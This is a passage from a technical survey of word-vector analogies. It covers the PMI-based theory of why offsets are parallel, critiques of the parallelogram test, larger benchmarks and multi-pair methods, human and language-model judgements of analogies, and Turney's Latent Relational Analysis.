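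Levy and Goldberg also tried a formula that compares only the direction of the offsets, maximising cos(D − C, B − A), so D no longer has to be near C. With word2vec vectors, it answered only 14.5% of the Google questions correctly. For man:woman::king:?, it can return feminine words that are not royal. But it did better than 3CosAdd (44.8% to 38.5%) on a test that supplied candidate pairs whose words were already related to each other. The direction does contain information about the relation, but in an open search, D also has to be close to C.

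### Why the offsets are parallel

With 3CosMul, simple counts did about as well as word2vec, so the pattern must already be in the counts. The theories that explain it start from a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance, called *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w)·p(c)) ] = log [ p(c|w) / p(c) ]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that w and c are neighbours, and p(c|w) is the probability of c among the neighbours of w. The PMI of two words is log 8 if they occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, and 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts.

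Imagine a table with a row for every word, a column for every possible neighbour and the PMI in each cell. In a second 2014 paper, Levy and Goldberg proved that Skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly compresses this table. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) outlines the proof, which takes only a few steps. Let x = w·c, let #(w, c) be the number of times w and c are neighbours, and let N be the total number of neighbour pairs. The random words pair w with c about k·#(w)·#(c)/N times, so the part of the training objective that involves this pair is

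#(w, c)·log σ(x) + k·(#(w)·#(c)/N)·log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

#(w, c)·σ(−x) = k·(#(w)·#(c)/N)·σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the best value of x is

x = log [ #(w, c)·N / (#(w)·#(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

So if training succeeds perfectly, the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector is their PMI minus a constant. In practice this holds only roughly. The proof assumes each dot product can take its best value independently of the others. As *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out, that requires at least as many dimensions as words, but real embeddings have only a few hundred. Word2vec also draws its random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power ¾, while the derivation assumes plain frequency.

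The condition for parallel offsets follows directly. Suppose that B − A = D − C. Take the dot product of both sides with any neighbour vector c and replace the dot products with PMI. The log k terms cancel:

PMI(B, c) − PMI(A, c) = PMI(D, c) − PMI(C, c)

The p(c) inside each PMI cancels too, which leaves

p(c|B) / p(c|A) = p(c|D) / p(c|C), for every neighbour c

The argument also works in reverse, provided that the neighbour vectors span the space, meaning that any two different offsets have a different dot product with at least one of them. A relation is then a constant offset exactly when it changes the probability of each neighbouring word by the same factor for every pair. If "she" is twenty times as common near "woman" as near "man", it must be twenty times as common near "queen" as near "king". "Throne" should be about equally common near both words in each pair. "Hive" breaks the condition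 because it is much more common near "queen" than near "king", but not much more common near "woman" than near "man".

The developers of GloVe, another widely used set of embeddings, had conjectured this condition. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for Skip-gram with negative sampling, assuming that the vectors reproduce the table exactly. They also proved a second result, which uses only the counts for the four words themselves. It relies on a quantity they call csPMI:

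csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

Under some further assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as their csPMI increases. An exact analogy forms a parallelogram, whose opposite sides have equal length, so it requires csPMI(A, B) = csPMI(C, D) and csPMI(A, C) = csPMI(B, D), with all four points in one plane. This result is less secure than the first. It assumes, for example, that a word's two vectors are the same up to a common scale, and that every word is equally likely to occur near itself. The measured correlation between csPMI and squared distance was only moderate, at about 0.5 in absolute value.

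Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrase instead. One set of words paraphrases another if the two sets make the same neighbouring words likely. On this account, "man is to woman as king is to queen" means that {king, woman} paraphrases {queen, man}, so that adding "woman" and taking away "man" turns "king" into "queen". Adding vectors can imitate this because the PMI of a set is nearly the sum of the PMIs of its members. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, writes the difference out exactly:

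PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + Δ

Δ = log [ p({a, b}|c) / (p(a|c)·p(b|c)) ] − log [ p({a, b}) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

The error Δ is zero if a and b are as strongly associated near c as they are in general. Explicit error terms are an advantage over theories that assume exactness. But Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that real analogies involve such paraphrases. A later reply is titled *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021). The account also does not explain why some groups of four words meet the paraphrase condition and others do not.

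Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose an answer to that question. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had drawn something similar in 1973, with eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, "son" at (0, 0, 0) and "aunt" at (1, 1, 1). Korchinski and colleagues assume that each attribute influences the neighbouring words independently, so its effect is a separate factor in the probability that two words occur together. Taking the logarithm turns the factors into a sum. With two attributes:

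PMI(king, c) = g(male, c) + r(royal, c)

PMI(queen, c) = g(female, c) + r(royal, c)

Here g is the contribution of gender and r is the contribution of royalty. Subtracting one line from the other removes r and leaves g(female, c) − g(male, c), the same difference as for "woman" minus "man". The condition on the ratios therefore holds for any two pairs whose words differ only in the same attribute. In this model, analogies are exact once the embedding has enough dimensions to represent all the attributes.

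The model explains several earlier observations, which Korchinski and colleagues checked using Wikipedia counts and the Google questions. Embeddings made from the logarithms of the ratios were more accurate than those made from the raw ratios. With logarithms, accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off. Real languages lack words for most combinations of attributes, so the researchers also simulated 12 attributes, kept only 15% of the possible words and added random noise to the counts. The embeddings still solved the analogies well.

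The most important test for unseen pairs uses words that never occur together, since word2vec might otherwise learn the link between "king" and "queen" directly. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed the co-occurrences of such pairs from the training text, and the analogies still held. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test by setting the table cells for a relation's word pairs to zero, and accuracy fell only slightly. Their model explains why the drop is small. Eight attributes give 256 words and 65,536 cells, but each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone, so the deletion affects just 256 cells. The other neighbours of "king" and "queen" still reflect the difference in gender.

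This result also bears on the two conditions of Ethayarajh and colleagues. If "king" and "queen" never occur together, their csPMI is minus infinity and the second condition fails completely, but the offset remains. The condition on ratios fails for only a few of the thousands of neighbouring words. It therefore explains parallel offsets better, while csPMI is more useful as a rough indicator of which relations the offset method will work for.

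The attribute model is still an idealisation. If vectors depended on attributes exactly as it assumes, whether a word has a given attribute could be computed exactly from its vector, using one linear formula per attribute. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, looked for such formulas in GloVe and word2vec. For most attributes, a flat boundary could separate the words that have the attribute from those that do not, but no attribute had an exact formula. The mismatch may be small for some vocabularies. When Quigley trained vectors to allow exact formulas, the new vectors kept 98–99% of the original variance for words from a set of psychological feature lists, but only 80–83% for a vocabulary from the dictionary database WordNet.

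### Which relations should carry over to unseen pairs

The theory predicts that the parallelogram rule will work for a pair of known words if the relation shifts their neighbours in the same way as it does for the example pair. The two words do not have to occur together. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much csPMI varies among the pairs of each Google relation, which gives some idea of how uniform the shift is:

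| Relation | Example | Accuracy | Variance of csPMI | Typical co-occurrences in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a well-known country | Athens:Greece | 95.4% | 0.35 | 3,437 |
| Nationality | Switzerland:Swiss | 91.8% | 1.65 | 3,147 |
| Comparative | great:greater | 87.2% | 1.16 | 195 |
| City and state | Chicago:Illinois | 74.4% | 2.98 | 4,483 |
| Opposite | possibly:impossibly | 55.4% | 3.00 | 49 |
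| Adverb from adjective | apparent:apparently | 50.0% | 1.99 | 46 |
| Currency | Angola:kwanza | 9.2% | 4.01 | 19 |

Across all 14 relations, the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.70. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the failure on currencies to rarity, since counts for rare pairs are noisy and embeddings reproduce them less accurately. But currency is the worst relation in both columns, so we cannot use these figures to separate the effect of rarity from that of uneven shifts. Frequency does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the rule does worse on cities and their states than on adjectives and their comparatives, even though cities and their states occur together about 23 times as often.

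The condition on ratios suggests why capitals are easy. Most of what distinguishes Paris from Oslo also distinguishes France from Norway, such as French names, politics and history. Context words for these topics have similar ratios in both pairs, which leaves the difference between a city and a country. A currency shares much less with its country. "Iran" occurs near words about wars, elections and football, while "rial" occurs mostly near words about money, so the offset includes much of what is particular to Iran. Adding the offset to another country's vector carries over these Iran-specific differences.

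By the same reasoning, vector offsets should work poorly for categories and their members. Going from "salmon" to "fish" means losing neighbours such as "smoked" and "upstream", while going from "rose" to "flower" means losing "thorn" and "petal". Each offset mostly removes what is specific to one member, so the offsets differ from pair to pair. The attribute model has the same limit, since a single yes-or-no switch cannot represent the step from a member to its category. Korchinski and colleagues say that their model does not cover attributes that form hierarchies.

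Words with several senses are another problem. A static vector mixes the neighbours of all the senses, in proportion to how often each one occurs. A relation between two particular senses will therefore produce a constant offset only if the other senses happen not to change the ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect open:closed::high:low to fail because all four words have many meanings, although the analogy makes sense to a reader.

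A new word has no vector to use as C, so the rule cannot be applied to it, whereas the students could place a BOF after a few analogies.

"Chicken" the bird and "chicken" the meat share one static vector, so the offset between these senses is zero. With a separate vector for each sense, the theory allows a partial transfer from "chicken" to "salmon". Both words gain neighbours such as "roast" and "sauce" in their meat sense, but "chicken" loses "farmyard" while "salmon" loses "river". The offset for "chicken" would therefore move "salmon" towards cooking words but not away from "river". Verbs such as "grasp" and "steal" should behave similarly when they are applied to information instead of physical objects. Both gain abstract nouns as neighbours, but people grasp concepts and steal secrets, so the offset for one verb would only approximately fit the other.

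## How much of the vector result is mere closeness

In the worked example of the parallelogram rule, the step from "man" to "woman" was long enough to carry "king" most of the way to "queen". Suppose the step is shorter. Woman now lies at (3, 1.4), while man, king and queen stay at (3, 1), (7, 1) and (7, 2.5). The rule gives

woman − man + king = (7, 1.4)

The point king − man + woman is 0.4 away from "king" and 1.1 away from "queen", so the nearest word is "king", which is a useless answer to man:woman::king:?. The standard test still records a success because the scoring program excludes the three question words and picks the nearest remaining word, "queen".

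The offset wasn't needed for that success, because queen is also the nearest remaining word to king itself. A program that ignored "man" and "woman" would have given the same answer, as would one that subtracted the offset instead of adding it and landed at (7, 0.6).

Turney's rule for the SAT questions compared words across the two pairs, so it fails on far analogies, where the pairs have little in common. But far analogies do not remove the closeness of C to D within the second pair. In answer:riddle::key:?, keys and locks have little in common with answers and riddles, yet "lock" is easy to guess from "key" alone.

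### Scores without the offset

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) trained word2vec on Wikipedia and a large collection of British web pages, then ran the Google analogy questions without excluding the question words as possible answers. The nearest word to B − A + C was C itself in 93% of cases and B in another 5%, so the method almost never works without that exclusion.

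He then restored the ban and compared the rule with methods that use less of the question:

| Method | The program picks the D that maximises |
|---|---|
| Parallelogram rule | cos(D, C + B − A) |
| Ignore A | cos(D, C + B) |
| C alone | cos(D, C) |
| Opposite direction | cos(D, C − (B − A)) |

He repeated the comparison for vectors that word2vec had learned from two, five or ten words of context on either side. The last two columns below follow from the margins he reports:

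| Context words on each side | Parallelogram rule | Ignore A | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

On the Google questions, with five words of context, using the offset scores 36 points higher than choosing the nearest neighbour of C. The three sets of vectors have similar overall scores but differ in how much the offset improves on the nearest neighbour. The vectors with the lowest overall score give the most evidence of consistent offsets, and with wider contexts more of the accuracy comes from neighbours alone.

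The averages also hide large differences between relations. For singular and plural nouns, C alone reached 70%, and even the opposite direction reached 45%. A high score on plurals therefore mostly means that "bananas" is the closest word to "banana". The simple methods did badly on adjectives and their superlatives, so success there is better evidence of a shared offset.

Linzen's other check was to reverse each question. If the step from Chicago to Illinois matches the step from Sacramento to California, the step back should work just as well. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% for cities and states, and from 90% to 53% for the capitals of well-known countries. The fall for cities can be explained by the fact that a state has several large cities and the test accepts only one, but this explanation doesn't apply to capitals. Across relations, the change in the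 rule's accuracy tracked the change in the accuracy of simply choosing C's nearest neighbour (r = 0.72), which suggests that a large part of what the test measures is whether D is that neighbour.

Linzen grants that a person would not answer "king" either. His narrower objection is that once a programmer has barred the solver from returning words in the question, a correct answer no longer shows that the relation exists as a direction in the space.

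### Why the program returns the question word

A short calculation shows how parallel two offsets have to be before the rule works unaided. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and write o for the offset B − A and o′ for the true offset D − C. The program prefers the right answer D to the question word C only if

(C + o) · D > (C + o) · C

Moving everything to one side gives (C + o) · (D − C) > 0, and multiplying out gives

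o · o′ > 1 − cos(C, D)

The agreement between the offsets has to outweigh the distance between C and D. The right-hand side equals half the squared length of o′, so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5.

In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) derived essentially this condition and measured its quantities in Google's pretrained word2vec vectors. The average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was 0.30 for grammatical endings and 0.03 for relations such as synonymy. Both are far below 0.5, so the program returns C.

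Researchers have disagreed about why C ends up as the nearest word. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, took the result to mean that the offset is usually too small to move the target point away from C. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors. On their account, adding B − A moves the target point a long way, but mostly in a direction that is specific to A and B and leads towards no word, so C remains the nearest. The measured lengths favour this explanation, which is worse for the parallelogram method because a short but accurate step would at least point in the right direction.

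### Forty relations in place of fourteen

The Google questions are also a narrow sample, since 57% of the semantic ones ask about capitals and countries, a relation that suits the rule. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each, which combine into 99,200 questions. Ten relations concern inflection (grammatical forms of one word), ten concern derivation (making one word from another), ten are lexicographic (the relations a dictionary records, such as synonymy) and ten are encyclopedic (facts about the world). For the semantic relations, BATS accepts more than one answer where several are correct, such as "mammal" and "canine" for "dog".

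GloVe vectors that answered 80.4% of the Google questions answered 28.5% of these. Rogers and colleagues ran the rule on BATS with another set of GloVe vectors, with the question words forbidden and then allowed:

| Relation type | Examples | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student:students, strong:stronger | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Encyclopedic | Athens:Greece, dog:bark | 26.3% | 10.8% |
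| Lexicographic | sofa:couch, car:engine | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Derivation | bake:baker, home:homeless | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| All | | 26.1% | 6.0% |

Scores vary just as widely within each type. With count-based vectors, Gladkova and colleagues got 77% on capitals, 33% on opposites such as up:down, 25% on male and female words such as king:queen, and 16% on exact synonyms. Animals and their sounds, which include the pairs Turney used to define relational similarity (dog:bark and cat:meow), scored 3%, and animals and their shelters (fox:den) scored zero. A typical mistake was to complete cherry:red::potato:? with "potatoes".

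A low score means that a single addition using one example pair did not find the answer, but other methods may still find it in the same vectors.

The ban on answering with a question word also occasionally lowers the rule's accuracy. In snow:white::sugar:? the right answer is "white", which the program may not give. In the data of Rogers and colleagues, accuracy rises with the closeness of B to D up to a cosine of 0.9, then falls to 10%, because at that point B and D are mostly the same word and the ban rules out the right answer.

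### Accuracy against the distance to the answer

For the closeness of C to D there is no such collapse. Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the cosine between C and the right answer and calculated the rule's accuracy in each group:

| Cosine between C and D | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 12.1% | 1.9% |
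| 0.4–0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% |

In the word2vec vectors, more than half of the questions have an answer whose cosine with C is below 0.5, and the rule gets at most 6.3% right in any group of these questions. The accuracy of the multiplicative formula, 3CosMul, varies with the cosine in nearly the same way.

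Closeness and regularity are hard to separate in this table. Grammatical forms of one word are close together and also change in a regular way, so some of the gradient may reflect the kind of relation and not the distance as such. One of the paper's smaller examples avoids the problem by holding C and D fixed. The question is always how to get from "marry" to "remarry", and only the example pair changes:

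| Example pair | Answer for "marry" |
|---|---|
| acquire:reacquire | fiancée |
| tell:retell | betrothed |
| invest:reinvest | marries |
| discover:rediscover | marrying |
| apply:reapply | remarry |

Of ten example pairs, only apply:reapply produced the right answer, "remarry". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same for all ten pairs, so it cannot explain the difference. The ten offsets must point in different directions, although the prefix "re-" means nearly the same thing in all of them. The margins were also tiny. With invest:reinvest, "remarry" had a cosine of 0.57 with the target point and ranked below "marries" at 0.59, while with apply:reapply it ranked first at 0.53.

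Rogers and colleagues draw a general conclusion that seems hard to dispute. A word is related to many others, and a vector space cannot place them all next to it. "Queen", "kings", "kingdom", "crown" and "monarch" cannot all be the nearest neighbour of "king". A method that needs the answer to be nearby will therefore work for whichever relations the training happened to favour. So for a new pair of known words, the rule's chance of success depends less on how well the example pair shows the relation than on how close the two new words already were.

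### Learning from many pairs

Part of the trouble is that a single example pair brings along whatever is peculiar to its two words, as Iran and the rial did. Averaging over ten pairs had already helped on the Google questions. 3CosAvg does the same for m example pairs, (A₁, B₁) to (Aₘ, Bₘ). It calculates the mean offset

ō = (1/m) Σᵢ (Bᵢ − Aᵢ)

and picks the D that maximises cos(D, C + ō). Peculiarities of single pairs tend to cancel, while whatever the pairs share remains.

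Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tested this and proposed a less obvious method, LRCos. It rephrases the question. In place of "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?", the program looks for a word that belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is close to France. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical classifier, learns the class from the example pairs. The words on the right (Tokyo, Beijing) are its positive examples, and the words on the left together with random words are its negative ones. The score of a candidate is

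score(D) = P(D belongs to the target class) × cos(D, C)

P(D belongs to the target class) = σ(w·D + b)

where σ is the same function as in word2vec's training, and w and b are the numbers that the regression learns.

The example with the short step from man to woman shows how this helps. Let the classifier put its boundary halfway between man and woman, at a femininity of 1.2, and let P = σ(4 × (femininity − 1.2)), where the 4 is an arbitrary choice of steepness. For C = king:

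| Candidate | P(female) | Cosine with king | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| man | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| woman | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| queen | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

"Queen" now wins even when the question words are allowed as answers. The same happens with real vectors. Rogers and colleagues found that LRCos scored 44.3% on BATS with the question words excluded and 44.7% with them allowed.

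Drozd and colleagues evaluated the methods on pairs that they had left out of the examples. They set aside two of the 50 pairs in a relation, learned from the other 48, and rotated. With Skip-gram vectors, the results on BATS were:

| Method | Example pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd (one offset) | 1 | 61.0% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 9.1% |
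| 3CosAvg | 48 | 69.8% | 15.2% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| LRCos | 48 | 87.2% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 15.4% |

The jump on derivation from 11% to 46% shows that the vectors contained information that a single offset could not capture. The comparison is uneven, though, because one method uses a single pair and the others use 48. The gain was also less consistent on the Google questions, where LRCos raised the score of 1,000-dimensional count-based vectors from 58% to 75% but lowered that of GloVe from 80% to 74%. In a separate test on Russian noun cases, which had plenty of pairs, accuracy stopped improving at about 50 examples.

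LRCos still depends on closeness. Where the cosine between C and the answer was between 0.3 and 0.4, LRCos raised accuracy with GloVe vectors from the rule's 12% to 37%. Where the cosine was below 0.1, the figures were 1.8% and 1.3%. Given lion:pride::bird:?, a single offset gave "ambition" instead of "flock", because the vector for "pride" mixes the group of lions with the feeling. LRCos made fewer nearest-neighbour mistakes but more in which the form was right and the word wrong, such as "realizes" for ask:asks::happen:?.

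The classifier in LRCos does generalise to new pairs, but only by recognising members of a class, such as a capital or an adverb that was not among its examples. The link between France and Paris in particular comes entirely from the cosine, which measures the same closeness that made the original result suspect. The method works well when the right-hand words form a coherent class, as words ending in "-ness" do, and badly for synonyms, because "couch" and "scream" have in common only that each is a synonym of something.

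### Does the pairing itself leave a trace?

If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing. Parallel offsets would then show that the vectors separate countries from capitals, but not that they record which capital belongs to which country. To test for this, Fournier and colleagues kept the left-hand words of each BATS relation in place, shuffled the right-hand words, and compared the offsets of the true pairs with those of the shuffled pairs. Their *pairing consistency score* is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means that the pairing makes no difference.

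| Relation type | Mean cosine between true offsets | Mean cosine between shuffled offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

In these word2vec figures, every relation type scores above chance. The vectors therefore do encode relations as directions to some degree, and critics who treat the analogy results as a pure artefact go too far. But for facts about the world, the offsets of shuffled pairs are nearly as parallel as those of true pairs, so most of what the offsets share is the step from one class to another.

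The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between embeddings. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built from both text and a database of general knowledge, scores 36% on inflection in the ordinary test, against 69% for word2vec. But its pairing consistency is higher (0.92 against 0.85), and the same reversal occurs on encyclopedic relations. Someone who used the ordinary test to choose vectors for extending relations to new pairs would pick the wrong ones if the method needs parallel offsets.

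The shuffling test compares the offsets of pairs that a person has already matched, so it doesn't test whether an offset can be used to find a missing word. A direction can be reliably better than chance and still be too imprecise to pick one word out of a vocabulary.

### What people answer

So far the yardstick has been a list of correct answers. Human answers are a different yardstick, and closeness turns out to matter for them as well. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited*, asked 486 people to complete several hundred four-term analogies in their own words and collected about 30 answers to each. They then ranked the whole vocabulary, more than two million words, by three rules and noted where the human answers fell:

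- The parallelogram rule ranks words by their cosine with B − A + C.
- The C rule ranks words by their cosine with C and ignores A and B.
- The nearest-neighbour rule, from a 1993 study by Sadler and Shoben, checks whether A is closer to B or to C. If B is closer, it ranks words by their closeness to C, and otherwise by their closeness to B.

Among the answers that the first two rules ranked differently, the C rule gave the better rank to 54% with word2vec vectors and to 57% with GloVe vectors. The parallelogram did slightly better on the most common answer to each question, but the difference was not significant.

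A lead of 54 to 46 is small, and it does not mean that people ignore the first pair. A good answer is normally both close to C and in the right relation to it, as "queen" is to "king", so a rule based only on closeness will also match answers that people reached by thinking about the relation. Still, it is striking that using A and B did not help more. Peterson and colleagues also allow that hurried participants may have chosen similar words because that is easier.

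In a further experiment, people therefore judged relations directly, rating how similar the relationships in two complete word pairs were on a scale from 1 to 7. The cosine between the two offsets predicted the ratings well for pairs such as farmer:tractor, where one word is the user and the other the tool. It failed completely for synonyms, for opposites, and for pairs such as harmony:discordant, in which the second word names something that the first is not. The reason is fairly clear from the synonyms. The offsets for car:auto and buy:purchase are both short, but a word's synonym should not lie in any particular direction, and cosine compares only direction.

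### What people accept as good

Peterson and colleagues had shown which words people produce. Liu and colleagues designed their comparison of people and language models to test whether the words produced make good analogies. Each of the six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, answered every stem 40 times, ten times for each of four wordings. Eight to ten people then rated each of 4,048 completed analogies, without having to think of an answer themselves.

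For each stem, the researchers took the models' average rating minus the human average and asked what predicted the difference. Their regression used the corresponding differences in three properties of the answers, all in standard units:

| Property of the answer D | Coefficient, all answers | Coefficient, most common answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram alignment, cos(B − A, D − C) in GloVe | 0.205 | 0.189 |
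| Closeness to C, cos(C, D) in GloVe | −0.097 | −0.141 |
| Frequency of the word | −0.192 | −0.173 |

Alignment raised the rating, while closeness to C, if anything, lowered it. Frequency also lowered it. For diary:person::crown:?, for example, raters preferred the models' "monarch" to the human favourite, "king". The right-hand column shows that the same properties made an answer good among the most common answers, where the models had no overall lead. This counts against the reading that the parallelogram merely describes something peculiar to language models.

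The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. When Liu and colleagues repeated the ranking analysis, closeness to C again gave a better average rank than the parallelogram, by about 27,000 places for human answers and 13,000 for the models' answers. The models were under no time pressure, so haste cannot fully explain why closeness predicts completions.

Average rank is a poor summary here, however. A rule that ranks an answer 5,000th has missed it, and ranking it 50,000th is no worse in practice but adds ten times as much to the average. One per cent of the human answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average rank. Among the first 33 candidates for each stem, the parallelogram caught more of the human answers than closeness did, and closeness overtook it only after that. The top of the list is the part that matters to someone who wants a program to propose a handful of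 candidates for an unseen pair.

These results support using the parallelogram to judge an answer much more strongly than using it to find one. The rule's first choice matched the word a person gave only 4.8% of the time. The correlation between an answer's alignment and its rating was about 0.19, which is clearly above zero but leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

These results also do not show that language models solve analogies by adding vectors. Liu and colleagues extracted the internal word vectors of the four open models at every fourth layer and measured alignment in them. Alignment in GloVe predicted the ratings with a coefficient of 0.193. Alignment in the models' own vectors reached 0.094 for Gemma and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the others, and it was weaker still when the vectors came from the words inside the analogy sentence. GloVe, an older and simpler set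 of vectors that the models do not use, thus described their answers best. The models may produce relation-preserving answers by means quite different from vector addition.

The last part of the study bears most directly on transfer. The researchers trained a single transformation of all the GloVe vectors so that B − A + C would land nearer to D, using 123,454 analogies assembled from 4,422 word pairs, none of which occurred in the human or model answers. This raised the share of human completions that the rule ranked first from 4.8% to 9.8%, the share in its top ten from 22% to 30%, and the correlation with the ratings from 0.16 to 0.24. A transformation learned from some pairs therefore improved the geometry for other pairs. The relations were not new, however, since the training pairs came from 81 types in the same taxonomy that supplied most of the test questions. Individual words could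 also appear in both training and test pairs. Even after training, closeness to C had a better average rank than the rule.

### One pair, several relations

An offset is also limited because it is a single vector, while a pair of words can have more than one relation. No amount of training on static vectors would fix this. Peterson and colleagues demonstrated the problem with groups of three pairs, such as nurse:patient, mother:baby and frog:tadpole. People rated the analogy nurse:patient::mother:baby 5.55 out of 7 and mother:baby::frog:tadpole 6.35, but they gave nurse:patient::frog:tadpole only 2.45. A mother cares for a baby and is also its parent. Nurse:patient shares the first relation, and frog:tadpole shares the second.

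If relations were points in a space, this pattern could not occur, because two points that are both near a third cannot be very far from each other. To turn that into a test, the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and used an old finding from psychology, that similarity s falls off exponentially with distance d, so s = e⁻ᵈ. The rule that one side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two together then becomes

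s(1, 3) ≥ s(1, 2) × s(2, 3)

For the nurse, the mother and the frog, the left-hand side is 0.24 and the right-hand side is 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68. Nine of the twelve groups broke the rule significantly. The researchers chose the groups for this purpose, so the count doesn't show how common such cases are.

An experiment on order used a broader sample of 500 randomly chosen comparisons between pairs. In 75 of them, ratings differed significantly depending on which pair people saw first, where chance would produce about 25. People rated angry:smile followed by exhausted:run at 4.76, presumably because an angry person does not want to smile and an exhausted one does not want to run. In the reverse order the rating was 2.36. Running makes a person exhausted, but smiling does not make anyone angry. The first pair determines which relation people look for in the second, whereas the cosine between two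 fixed offsets is the same in either order.

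## Representing the word pair itself

An offset is the difference between two word vectors, each learned separately from all the contexts of its word. Sentences that contain both words get no special weight, although they often show the relation most directly. For example, the phrase "volume in quarts" links a unit to the quantity it measures. The alternative to subtraction is to give the pair its own vector. Methods that do this derive the vector from different sources, so they differ in what data they need before they can handle a new pair.

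### Latent Relational Analysis

Turney's earlier phrase-counting method answered 47% of the 374 SAT questions using 64 hand-picked joining expressions ("of", "for", "to" and so on). Its successor, Latent Relational Analysis, finds the joining expressions automatically. Turney introduced it in *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (2005) and described it in full a year later. He illustrates the steps with an SAT question in which the program has to choose the pair whose relation is most like that of quart:volume from day:night, mile:distance, decade:century, friction:heat and part:whole.

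For each word in a pair, the program first takes the ten most similar words from an automatically compiled thesaurus and substitutes them one at a time. This turns quart:volume into 20 alternatives, including gallon:volume, liter:volume and quart:turnover. The program keeps the three whose words occur together most often in short phrases. It drops quart:turnover because its words never occur together in such phrases, but it keeps pumping:volume along with gallon:volume and liter:volume.

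Next, the program searches 50 billion words of web text for phrases of up to five words that start with one member of a pair and end with the other, with at least one word in between. For "quart" and "volume", it finds phrases such as "volume in quarts" and "quart of spray volume". It turns these into patterns by replacing none, some or all of the words in between with wild cards. The middle of "quart of spray volume" gives the four patterns "of spray", "of ANY", "ANY spray" and "ANY ANY". This typically produces millions of patterns, so the program keeps the 4,000 that match the most pairs.

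The counts go into a table with a row for each pair and a column for each pattern. Both orders get their own rows and columns, because "volume in quarts" is different evidence from "quarts in volume". For the SAT questions, the table has 17,232 rows and 8,000 columns. A pattern that occurs about equally often with every pair does not help to distinguish relations, so the program reduces its weight. If pᵢ is the share of a column's total that falls in row i, and m is the number of rows, then

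H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

weight = 1 − H / log m

A pattern spread evenly over all m rows has H = log m and weight 0, and a pattern that occurs with only one pair has H = 0 and weight 1. Each count x becomes weight × log(x + 1).

About 94% of the cells are still zero. To smooth the table, the program applies singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table X as a product of three matrices:

X = UΣVᵀ

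The matrix Σ lists how much each of a set of independent directions contributes to the table, from strongest to weakest. Keeping the strongest 300 gives the best 300-dimensional approximation of the table. Each pair is now a vector of 300 numbers instead of 8,000, and two pairs can be similar even if they share few exact patterns.

Finally, the program compares pairs by cosine. With the original pair and three substitutes on each side, one answer option requires 16 comparisons:

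| | mile:distance | feet:distance | mile:length | length:distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quart:volume | 0.525 | 0.464 | 0.634 | 0.499 |
| liter:volume | 0.736 | 0.687 | 0.745 | 0.576 |
| gallon:volume | 0.763 | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.615 |
| pumping:volume | 0.412 | 0.439 | 0.446 | 0.491 |

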